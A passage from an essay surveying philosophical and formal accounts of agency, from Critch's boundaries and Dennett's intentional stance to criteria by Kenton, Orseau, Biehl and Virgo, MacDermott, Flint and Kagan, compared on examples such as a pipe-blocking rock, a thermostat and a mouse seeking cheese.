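Critch thinks boundaries are less arbitrary than most preferences because their definition uses only information and causation. He conjectures that different living systems would tend to develop norms for respecting them. For example, two single-celled organisms can open their membranes to exchange DNA without violating each other's boundaries, so long as each one's own decision rule governs the opening. This amounts to a claim that boundaries are natural abstractions. Critch expects there is a theorem here but has not proved one.

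Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the foundations of agency, agreed with most of the post but found the clean split into active and passive parts unrealistic. Some parts of a boundary may be controlled by both sides, and others by neither. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, but Garrabrant doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

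A boundary is not enough for agency. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a forum post, gives the example of a rock, whose boundary is clear and outlasts that of any animal. Critch's fourth step does not exclude rocks, because he allows any function of V, A and P as a decision rule, and a rule on which the rock stays as it is predicts the rock very well.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's own approach, *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), starts from a set of possible worlds and does not look for the correct boundary. A Cartesian frame can be pictured as a table in which each row is an option for the agent, each column is a possible environment, and each entry is the world that results from that pair. The agent can ensure an outcome if some row contains only worlds with that outcome.

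Suppose Ann and Ben each control one lamp, so there are four possible worlds. If Ann is the agent, she has two options, Ben's choice is part of her environment, and she cannot ensure that both lamps are lit. If Ann and Ben together are the agent, that agent has four options and can ensure that both are lit. Both frames describe the same four worlds correctly, and nothing in the mathematics makes either the real one. Whether a pair or a larger group can have preferences of its own is a separate question.

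Critch describes his definition as close to a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent further divided into viscera and boundary. The extra structure lets him compare divisions by how much they leak, using a score that Cartesian frames lack.

### What changes when the line moves

The choice of boundary affects what counts as the best thing for an agent to do. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before processing it. We can treat the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game without changing the program's behaviour, but the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward available from each situation, generally differs between the two.

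Where we draw the agent's boundary can also change the optimal policy. In a simplified version of Jiang's example, a player first takes one of two routes and then guesses whether a hidden card is red or black. The card is red with probability 0.5 on the first route and 0.9 on the second. A player who can't see the card should take the second route and guess red. A player who can see it will win every time, so both routes are equally good. If we count the means of seeing the card as part of the agent, the choice of route no longer matters.

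Jiang points out that demonstrations from a player who sees the card can be useless to someone learning by imitation who doesn't see it. The same difference can mislead an observer trying to infer preferences. If the observer wrongly assumed that both players were in the same position, they might conclude that the player who sees the card doesn't care about winning.

The average reward that a fixed way of behaving earns, from a given distribution of starting points, is the same wherever we draw the boundary. What a system does therefore depends less on the boundary than what would be optimal for it. Whether the system is an agent at all might also depend on the boundary, but that goes further than Jiang's claim.

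### The stick and the notebook

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson asked whether the self of a blind man walking with a stick begins at the tip of the stick, at the handle, or somewhere in between. Information travels from the pavement to the tip, the handle, the hand, the nerves and the brain. In a simple chain like this, every link screens the brain off from everything before it, so there is a Markov blanket at the tip, another at the handle and another at the skin. Screening off gives us no reason to choose one of them as the boundary of the self.

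In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and should count as part of his mind.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has used Markov blankets to argue that the mind stops at the sensory surface. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that living things have many blankets, which change over time. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, also use blankets to argue for nested boundaries that sometimes include objects in the environment. Both sides use the same mathematics, so their disagreement must come from further assumptions about which blanket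 matters.

### Are humans easy cases?

For a healthy adult, several ways of drawing the boundary nearly agree. The skin, the cells that carry the person's genome, and the reach of the nervous system all pick out almost the same body, and the person's memory follows that body from day to day. This agreement is better evidence that human bodies are natural units than any result about Markov blankets, because it is the same kind of redundancy that the category of dogs has, where many different features pick out the same animals.

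Drawing a person's boundary by their genome leaves small exceptions, but they rarely matter. A transplanted kidney has another person's genome, and a cochlear implant has no genome but stimulates the wearer's auditory nerve. We can usually say what the wearer wants without deciding whether the implant is part of them.

The notebook matters more, because Otto has different options without it. An AI system that tidied it away would be moving his property on one view and damaging his memory on the other. He would object either way, but how serious the harm is depends on which view is right.

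Pregnancy is a hard case because a fetus is inside the mother's skin but has its own genome and, in time, its own nervous system. One commenter on Critch's post asked how a theory of boundaries should describe a baby that gradually acquires them, or a dying person who loses them over years. With enough data, we could track infiltration and exfiltration week by week, but we would still have to choose how low they must be before mother and fetus count as two systems.

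## Whether agency is in the world or in the way we interpret it

A rock has as clear a boundary as a mouse, so something other than its boundary must make the mouse an agent. On one view, having beliefs and desires is like having a virus, a fact about what is inside the animal. On another, it is like having style, which depends on who is judging. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) rejects this choice in *True Believers*, arguing that beliefs are perfectly objective but that we can detect them only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and checking how well it works.

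### Three stances

Dennett calls such strategies stances. In the physical stance, we work out what a thing consists of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. We can then predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and we have to go back to physics to predict what it will do.

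In the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. By default we assume that people want food, comfort and survival, and that they know the relevant facts about their surroundings. We need a special explanation to attribute unusual beliefs or desires to them.

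According to Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts across many situations has beliefs in the full sense. People easily meet this condition, as do most mammals and chess programs. We can choose whether to adopt the stance, but not how accurately it predicts behaviour. In chess, it rarely predicts the opponent's exact move but usually rules out about nine in ten of the legal moves.

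### When a pattern is real

Prediction works only if there is some order to exploit. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test for whether such order is real. He used one program to print six rectangles, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The program alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars, and then adds random errors. The rectangles differ only in the share of wrong dots, from 1 percent in the cleanest to 50 percent in the noisiest.

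Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Dennett says that the data contain a real pattern if some description is shorter than this list, whether or not anybody has found it. The description may include exceptions, as in "five bars, except for these dots". With 1 percent noise, an efficient code needs only about 70 bits to record which dots are wrong. That number rises to about 420 at 10 percent, 730 at 25 percent and 820 at 33 percent, so a description that uses the bars is still shorter than the list when a third of the dots are wrong. At 50 percent, recording the wrong dots takes all 900 bits, so there is no pattern left, even though the same program drew the image.

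The saving depends on the code. Listing the position of each wrong dot separately takes about ten bits per dot, which would use up the saving once noise reached 10 percent. We also can't save bits by calling a rectangle "F" and sending one letter, because a naming system that covered every possible rectangle would need names 900 bits long.

A real pattern may also be invisible to some observers. If we rewrite the dots of a noisy rectangle as a string of hexadecimal digits, hardly anyone will notice the bars, though a creature with other senses might. A pattern can therefore pass Dennett's test without being a natural abstraction. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) also questions whether compression can justify calling patterns in high-level models real, given how data scientists work.

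Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one rule. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Some small arrangements, called gliders, travel across the grid and can serve as parts of a computer. Such a computer might take up about ten trillion cells and play chess against itself. We could predict its future perfectly by applying the rule to every cell repeatedly. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could skip nearly all of this work and predict its next move by looking for a good one.

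### Two good interpretations of one person

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Suppose Jones bets on the next dot using the simple bars and accepts losing a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he loses only one bet in twenty, but he has to calculate for much longer. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place more bets.

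Dennett then has the two men interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Even if she does, Brown's interpretation is not necessarily better, since Jones may have predicted other things more accurately, such as what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks the two could predict her behavior equally well in the long run, with no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs, so the choice between them would be up to the observer.

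The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett finds the comparison flawed because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live, whereas switching temperature scales never changes the prediction of whether a pond will freeze.

It isn't clear that such a tie would last. Suppose each man gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and they are never wrong together. They then disagree 200 times, and each is right in half of those cases. Someone who listened to both would do no better on those 200, but would know in advance which ones they were and could be certain of the other 800. This is a large gain by Dennett's measure, since correcting either man's predictions takes about 470 bits and correcting the combined predictions takes 200. The combined description has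 to include both interpretations, but the extra length becomes negligible over enough predictions. An AI that served Ella would do best to keep both interpretations and ask her about the points where they differ.

The Bactra Review of *Brainchildren* describes a method for building the smallest model that predicts a source's signals as well as any pattern in them allows, provided the source keeps producing signals of the same kind. When the review appeared, nobody had proved that only one such model exists, so the method did not yet rule out Dennett's ties.

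### Does everything have goals?

Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance would make even a lectern an agent. We could correctly predict that the lectern in his lecture room will stay where it is by treating it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. He replies that we learn nothing by doing this, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

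Saying that a rock rolls downhill because it wants to fails for the same reason. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* uses a rock sliding down a slope as an example of where the physical stance is most useful, since the laws of motion and friction give precise predictions. Taking the rock's goal seriously would even mislead us, because a rock that wanted to reach the bottom would try to get out of the first hollow it landed in. We would have to keep amending the goal until it matched the predictions we already had from physics.

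This rules out rocks but leaves the status of thermostats unclear. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without mentioning beliefs, while other people find "it thinks the room is warm enough" a useful shortcut. Dennett accepts that there is no sharp point at which a control device becomes a believer.

### The perfect physicist

If the stance is only a way of saving effort, a being with unlimited computing power would not need it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this point to Dennett by imagining Martians who predict the stock market by tracking every particle. To them we would be like thermostats, and our beliefs would seem to exist only for observers as limited as we are.

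Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a broker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, yet might not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human predict what will happen after a woman tells her husband on the phone to pick up some wine on the way home, since he is bringing his boss to dinner. The human, who hears only her side of the call, predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the route to reach the same prediction, so the human's success looks like magic to it. Dennett admits a flaw in the story, because a Martian who makes bets with a human is already treating that human as a being with beliefs.

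The order for 500 shares behaves like a natural abstraction, since nothing else about the broker's movements affects the market. However, the market would react the same way whatever the broker's reasons were, so inferring the desires behind the order would require observing many more of the broker's actions, as it did for the person with two goals.

### The lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether a system is intelligent depends on its internal processing as well as its behaviour. Block rejects the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything somebody might type. He imagines programmers who list every possible opening remark and write one sensible reply to each, then do the same for every possible answer to those replies, and so on until they have a table that covers a whole conversation. A machine that looked up its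 lines in this table would talk like an intelligent person, but Block denies that it would have any intelligence. He doesn't require the processing to be like ours, and says that Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be fully intelligent.

Dennett called the lookup table a "fantasy", as quoted in *GAZP vs. GLUT*. *True Believers* gives a fuller answer, though it does not mention Block. It argues that each small increase in what a system can handle multiplies its internal complexity, so anything finite and fast that is as versatile as a human must have some efficient way of representing the world. There are about 10¹⁴⁸ ways to type 100 characters on a 30-key keyboard, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so no physical table could have an entry for each. According to *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), physical limits on storing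 and moving information mean that a memorising machine could pass for a human for a few seconds at most.

Block can grant that nobody could build the table, because his claim is about what intelligence is. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to him, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. Someone looking for agents in the actual world can set the machine aside, because physical limits rule it out. A smaller worry is that we could detect a mind at work and be wrong about where it is, since the machine's answers contain a real pattern by Dennett's test, but the programmers put it there.

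### Four conditions and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, put much more weight on the interpreter. Most of them work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. They start from a standard definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to reach them. They argue that we cannot tell whether a system meets any of these conditions until we have made an independent choice:

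- We can usually draw the boundary in several sensible places, and the agent's optimal behaviour may change with it, as Jiang showed.
- A bird is the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall is not the source of its fall when a wrecking ball hits it. But a causal analysis can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, or that a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock. Excluding such goals takes some further principle.
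- A fixed rule that assigns an action to each situation gives different outputs for different inputs, which may count as adapting. It is also the same rule throughout, so we may equally say that it never adapts.

Together these choices make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system's agency can only be judged relative to a frame, and they describe the choices in it as arbitrary. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames for later work.

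### Relative without being arbitrary

The case that agency is relative is stronger than the case that the choices it depends on are arbitrary. Velocity is relative too. A passenger walking forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the platform, and neither figure is the real one. But only one figure is correct in each frame, a simple rule converts between the frames, and observers in both agree about whether two trains will collide. Some frames are also easier to work in. Describing motion from a spinning merry-go-round requires adding an outward force that isn't needed when we describe the same motion from the ground.

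The dispute about adaptivity looks similar. Both sides can agree that the output changes with the input while the rule stays the same, and differ only over whether to call that adapting. Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, and that what matters is what it adapts to. With goals, however, we can compare frames by how well they predict. A frame that gives the rock goals adds to the description without predicting anything new. So frames that lead to opposite conclusions aren't necessarily equally good.

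Physicists can convert any velocity from one frame to another, but nobody has a general rule for doing this with agency, and Ella's two interpreters could not convert one account of her into the other. Prediction may not single out a best frame either, since accuracy takes effort and observers differ in how much effort they can make. Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, but suggest that Dennett's idea might become one if somebody formalised it in terms of predictive or explanatory power. Several formal criteria for agency are attempts at something of this kind.

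### A useful summary

According to one argument in AI safety, describing systems as agents predicts their behaviour well, but agency is not a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is rather than our interests. On this view, humans act on a mix of impulses, emotions and habits, and AI systems trained on human text are just as messy. Calling a system an agent summarises other facts about it, such as how it maintains its boundary, models itself and processes information. The argument draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person's identity over time is only a convenient description of more basic facts. The term "agent" works well when people apply it to each other, but applying it to AI systems may also lead us to assume that real agents maximise a single consistent goal, and to treat anything else as an imperfect version of that.

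Critics have asked what standard agency fails to meet. On a view they associate with Quine, a concept that is useful in science qualifies as a natural kind, and agency is as useful as many concepts in biology. A defender of the argument conceded that our interests also affect which boundaries seem clear, so "natural kind" may not itself be a natural kind. Others objected that the argument is about ideal rationality rather than agency, since many theories of agency don't involve maximisation. Some thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any creature that can sense and move. One sceptic replied that the word has so many senses, in AI, finance, ethics and psychology, that they share no single concept.

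According to this argument, agency resembles useful constructs such as temperature. But temperature is also the standard example of a natural latent, so a useful summary can also be a natural abstraction. The comparison does raise a doubt about how widely the concept of agency applies. Temperature summarises a gas well at equilibrium but badly during an explosion, and "agent" might likewise summarise people well but some AI systems badly.

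### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, together with accountability, rather than a property of an individual, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the situation. They take up a proposal by the sociologist Fabian Anicker and colleagues to study when people start treating something as an agent, instead of asking what agency really is. This is easy to observe in some languages, such as Samoan, where grammar can give clues to whether a speaker sees somebody as an agent. Anicker and a co-author also found that some people who had talked with a chatbot described it as agent-like in a questionnaire, while others did not.

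Such studies can show how attributions vary, but not whether any of them is mistaken. Block describes a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it, and by Dennett's standard that counts against treating it as a believer, whatever its users felt.

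Accountability depends on what people accept. Timaite and Castelle warn that companies can benefit if the public sees their products as agents, because blame can then shift from the company to the product. Even accurate predictions of a chatbot's behavior don't settle who is accountable for it.

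## Formal criteria for agency and where they disagree

Dennett left it to each observer to judge when treating something as an agent is useful. Since 2018, several research groups have proposed definitions precise enough to replace that judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Different definitions require different information about a system, and one can classify a thermostat as an agent while another does not.

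### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it stops the water as well as a plug would, because it wouldn't do anything differently if the pipe were wider.

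Their main example is a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

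0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. If we put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, the success probabilities for left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. They also swap if we leave the cheese's placement unchanged and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that kept choosing right after either change would be like the rock.

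The mouse has to find out about the change, for example over many trials. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate the outcome of one trial, such as where the mouse ended up, from the mechanism behind it, such as how slippery the ice is in general. Their method needs a list of variables and a set of experiments in which we change each mechanism and see what else responds. It consists of three algorithms:

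1. The first finds out what responds to what. It changes one thing at a time, holds everything else fixed, and draws an arrow to whatever changes. The mouse's way of choosing responds to both the ice and the cheese. The algorithm then cuts links to see which of them matters for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, it would stop responding to the ice, so the ice matters only as a means. Its response to the cheese doesn't depend on anything further along.
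2. The second turns these arrows into a diagram of decisions and goals. The mouse's move is a decision, because it responds to something that matters for its own sake, and getting the cheese is the goal. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.
3. The third works backwards, from a diagram of decisions and goals to the responses that an experiment should find.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents make the best choice after every change. When the assumptions fail, the method can merge a human and a robot that share exactly the same goal into one agent, or miss an agent that can affect its own payoff only by influencing how another agent chooses. The answer also depends on which variables are listed. If we left out the cheese, the method would label the mouse's position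 as its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this and call the choice of variables a frame, the term that Abel and colleagues later used for agency in general.

One criterion counts a system as an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, most programs trained by reinforcement learning would behave differently only if somebody retrained them, so the training process is an agent and the finished program generally isn't. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of functional agency on this criterion, leaving aside whether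 the system experiences anything.

### Goals against input-output rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had earlier proposed a criterion that needs no experiments, only a record of what a system sensed and did and a model of its surroundings. An observer compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that assigns outputs to inputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it, with some rate of error. The observer averages over many possible devices to get D, the probability of the record if the system is a device, and over many possible agents to get A, its probability if the system is an agent. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

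P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues calculated the odds that a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons was an agent rather than a device. Each possible agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The possible devices react only to the cell in front of them and to their own last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell below one in a hundred million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They rose to nearly 100,000 to 1 when it reached the blue balloon, because that balloon was hard to reach at all, even though the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough.

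In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would call this triangle a device, while one who allowed for occasional changes would be almost certain that it was an agent. Since people often change their minds, the choice between these assumptions affects how well the criterion works on them. The criterion also has no third category for systems that are neither agents nor orderly devices. A triangle that moved at random for 100 steps was classified as a device with probability 0.92.

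Kenton and colleagues object that a criterion based only on a system's actual behavior may count the pipe rock as an agent. The formulas from the grid experiment support this objection. Suppose the rock stays put for ten steps. If its only options are staying and rolling away, devices and agents both produce this record with probability 1/11, and the probability that the rock is an agent stays at 50 percent however long we watch. If it can stay or move in any of four directions, and there is one possible goal for each of these five options, devices produce the record with probability 1/1,001 and agents with probability about 1/55, so the probability that the rock is an agent rises to 95 percent.

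This verdict arises because the set of devices gives no special weight to simple rules. If "never move" had a tenth of the weight, the devices would give the record a probability of about 0.1, and the rock would be a device with probability of about 0.85. Orseau and colleagues recommend giving more weight to rules with shorter descriptions, but an observer with unlimited computing power could then include a device that works out the best action for any goal. Describing an agent as a device would take only a fixed extra length, so the evidence for agency could never exceed a fixed amount. They suggest also penalising long computations, and conclude that the probability of agency depends on the observer's abilities and background knowledge.

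### States that can be read as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently read a system's internal states as beliefs. They assume that we know its whole mechanism, which consists of a set of internal states, a rule for how inputs change the state, and an output that depends only on the state. We then have to supply a decision problem of a standard kind, called a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP. It has a hidden state, signals that give some information about that state, and rewards. We also have to match each internal state to a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. The interpretation must satisfy two conditions:

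- Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new belief is the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.
- In every internal state, the output is the best possible action given the belief.

An agent is a system together with an interpretation of this kind. Biehl and Virgo show that such systems exist with an example based on a classic decision problem with two hidden states. Their machine stores one number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability of the first hidden state. It takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other action when it is higher.

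Biehl and Virgo's criterion doesn't require the hidden state to exist or the beliefs to be true, so a deluded agent is still an agent. This makes the criterion very easy to satisfy. Any machine without randomness passes if the hidden state is taken to be the machine's own state, the machine is taken to be certain of it, and the reward is 1 for whatever the machine does in that state and 0 for everything else. Its beliefs then update correctly and it always takes the best action. Under this interpretation, the pipe rock is an agent whose goal is to stay where it is. Dennett rejected the same reading of a lectern because it told us nothing new, but Biehl and Virgo's conditions don't require an interpretation to be informative.

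In other ways, the criterion is strict. A machine that always tosses an internal coin to choose its next output can't pass. Both results of the toss follow the same belief and input, so they must lead to the same new belief and therefore the same best action. The definition also excludes systems that only approximate Bayes' rule. Biehl and Virgo offer it as one example of a precise definition and don't claim that its assumptions are realistic. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), from the same research programme, interprets only a system's outward behaviour, not its internal states.

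### How much better a goal predicts than guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Two of them had worked on *Discovering Agents*. The calculation needs a causal model, the system's actual behaviour, and a goal that it might have. For every level of success that is possible, it finds the most random behaviour that achieves that level on average. These behaviours range from perfect pursuit of the goal, through random choice, to perfect avoidance of it. The score is how much better the closest of them predicts the system's decisions than guessing does:

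score = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here q is one of the predicted behaviours, d is a decision, s is what the system senses when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or right, and a mouse that can tell where the cheese is moves towards it with probability 0.8. The closest prediction also gives 0.8 to moving towards the cheese, so the average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse therefore scores 0.19, while one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that avoided the cheese with probability 0.8 would also score 0.19, because the measure counts systematic failure as well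 as success. They mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

The score doesn't change if we rescale the goal, and it is always zero for a goal the system cannot affect. It also depends on how hard the goal is. In a test on a small grid with a cliff, the score of the best policy for reaching a target area fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the area grew from one square to two, because more policies would do well by luck. If we don't know the goal, we can search for the one with the highest score. The highest score barely fell in the same test, because the policy always went to the nearest target square and so behaved like a policy for reaching only that square.

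The formula can, oddly, give the rock the same score as a perfect mouse. If the rock's options are staying and rolling away, only staying blocks the water, and the rock always stays, so it scores 0.69 per step. If staying is its only option, it scores ln 1, which is zero. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a hot one also gets the maximum of 0.69 per decision for keeping the temperature near its setting. If we rewire the heater to cool the room, every decision becomes wrong, but the score remains 0.69, even though this change disqualifies the thermostat under Kenton and colleagues' criterion.

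MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their measure. If the range of possible goals is wide enough, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so the target should be something further away than the actions. A system can get a misleadingly low score if the measurement leaves out what it aims at. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different situations.

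### Systems that settle on a target

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" (quoted by Kenton and colleagues). To apply this definition, we need to know how the system changes over time, but we don't need to know its internal workings or divide it into agent and environment.

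A room with a working thermostat fits this description because it ends up near the set temperature whether it starts hot or cold. The pipe rock doesn't fit, since it isn't moving towards anything and wouldn't return if pulled out. A marble in a bowl also fits, although few people would call it an agent. Kenton and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't identify which part of an optimising system is the agent. Flint adds that we can redirect the agent part, but Kenton and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because changing almost any variable will alter the outcome. Turning the dial changes the room's final temperature, but opening a window can too.

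### Criteria that look at internal processing

Some recent proposals start from the view that no test of behaviour can be enough. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes:

- Class I systems have no memory and simply pass on their input, perhaps louder or softer and with some noise, so that we could work out the input from the output.
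- Class II systems transform their input, and may remember earlier inputs, but by a rule that never changes.
- Class III systems also change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but don't claim that all of them are. This caution seems wise, because adaptive noise-cancelling headphones, which keep adjusting their own filter according to the noise that remains, appear to be in Class III. The boundary between Classes I and II is also unclear. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and bang-bang thermostats in Class II, although both kinds switch the heating fully on or off.

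They give several reasons for looking beyond behaviour. If we infer agency only from behaviour, behaviour becomes the definition of agency and we can no longer ask whether it is misleading. Circumstances can also hide an ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards. And two systems can perform equally well for different reasons, for example because one maximises a reward and the other tries to keep as many paths open as possible. The poker example counts only against criteria that rely on actual behaviour, so it doesn't count against Kenton and colleagues, who can ask what the player would have done with other cards.

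Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object that predicting a system from the outside by attributing goals to it doesn't explain what causes its actions. They cite Kenton and colleagues and Biehl and Virgo as examples of this approach. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions. Most formal work starts at the first level, whereas philosophical discussions of free will and responsibility usually assume the fourth.

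In their model of the fourth level, states such as desires set targets for the body, and feedback moves the body towards them. The body settles when it reaches a target, and a new target starts a new action. The order of the targets obeys its own laws, which the laws governing the parts do not determine. This last claim is disputed. Something in the brain must presumably record which target is in force, and a complete physical description would include that record, so it is not obvious that the order is still independent of the laws governing the parts.

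### Verdicts on six systems

The table applies five of these criteria and Kagan and colleagues' requirement to the same six systems. Kenton and colleagues discuss all six. Many of the other entries come from the calculations and arguments above. A dash means neither settles the case.

| Criterion | Rock that blocks a pipe | Thermostat | Thermostat with its designers | Trained and frozen policy | Human | Firm |
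|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | 50 or 95 percent, depending on its options | Borderline | – | Yes, for a strong Go player | Probably, if goals may change | – |
| Biehl and Virgo | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | – | Yes, if it has no randomness | Only if the model has no randomness or updates exactly | – |
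| MacDermott and colleagues | 0.69 per step, or 0 if it has one option | 0.69 per decision | – | Often well above 0 | 0.37 per choice for someone who saves money 9 times in 10 | The same, if it picks the more profitable of two prices 9 times in 10 |
| Flint | No | Yes, with its room | – | Yes, with its surroundings, if it reliably reaches its goal | Yes, with the town, for someone who gets home from anywhere in it | – |
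| Kagan and colleagues (necessary condition only) | Fails | Fails | – | Fails if its rule is fixed | Passes | – |

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat and the Go player only informally. A thermostat is borderline because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Describing the Go player, the network that proposes moves in DeepMind's program AlphaGo, as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while describing its goal of winning at Go takes very little.

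### Where the disagreements come from

The criteria disagree about the rock because some depend only on what a system does, while others also depend on what it would do if conditions changed. A rock and a well-designed plug behave identically as long as the pipe stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues grant that testing a system under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from accidental ones. It might also separate ends from means. In the first mouse example, the mouse can influence the cheese only through its position. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a score for position must then be at least as high as the score for cheese, so their measure can't show that the mouse cares only about the cheese. An experiment that provided cheese regardless of the mouse's position could show this.

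However, the result of the counterfactual test can depend on how the system is modelled. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the same model of a mouse can be drawn with or without separate variables for its mechanisms, and the method finds an agent only when they are included. The test also requires a way of telling the system about the change. A frozen program that can read might pass if we told it that two buttons now do the opposite of their labels, but one that cannot take in this information would fail. So whether a frozen policy counts as an agent depends partly on what it can learn without changing its parameters.

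The criteria also differ on whether to look inside the system. Block's imaginary machine looks up its side of a conversation in a huge table. Its behaviour matches a person's, so any score based only on behaviour must be the same for both. But its table never changes, so by Kagan and colleagues' definitions it belongs in Class II and can't be an agent. Criteria that look inside aren't always stricter. Biehl and Virgo's criterion requires the complete mechanism, yet it is the one that the rock passes most easily.

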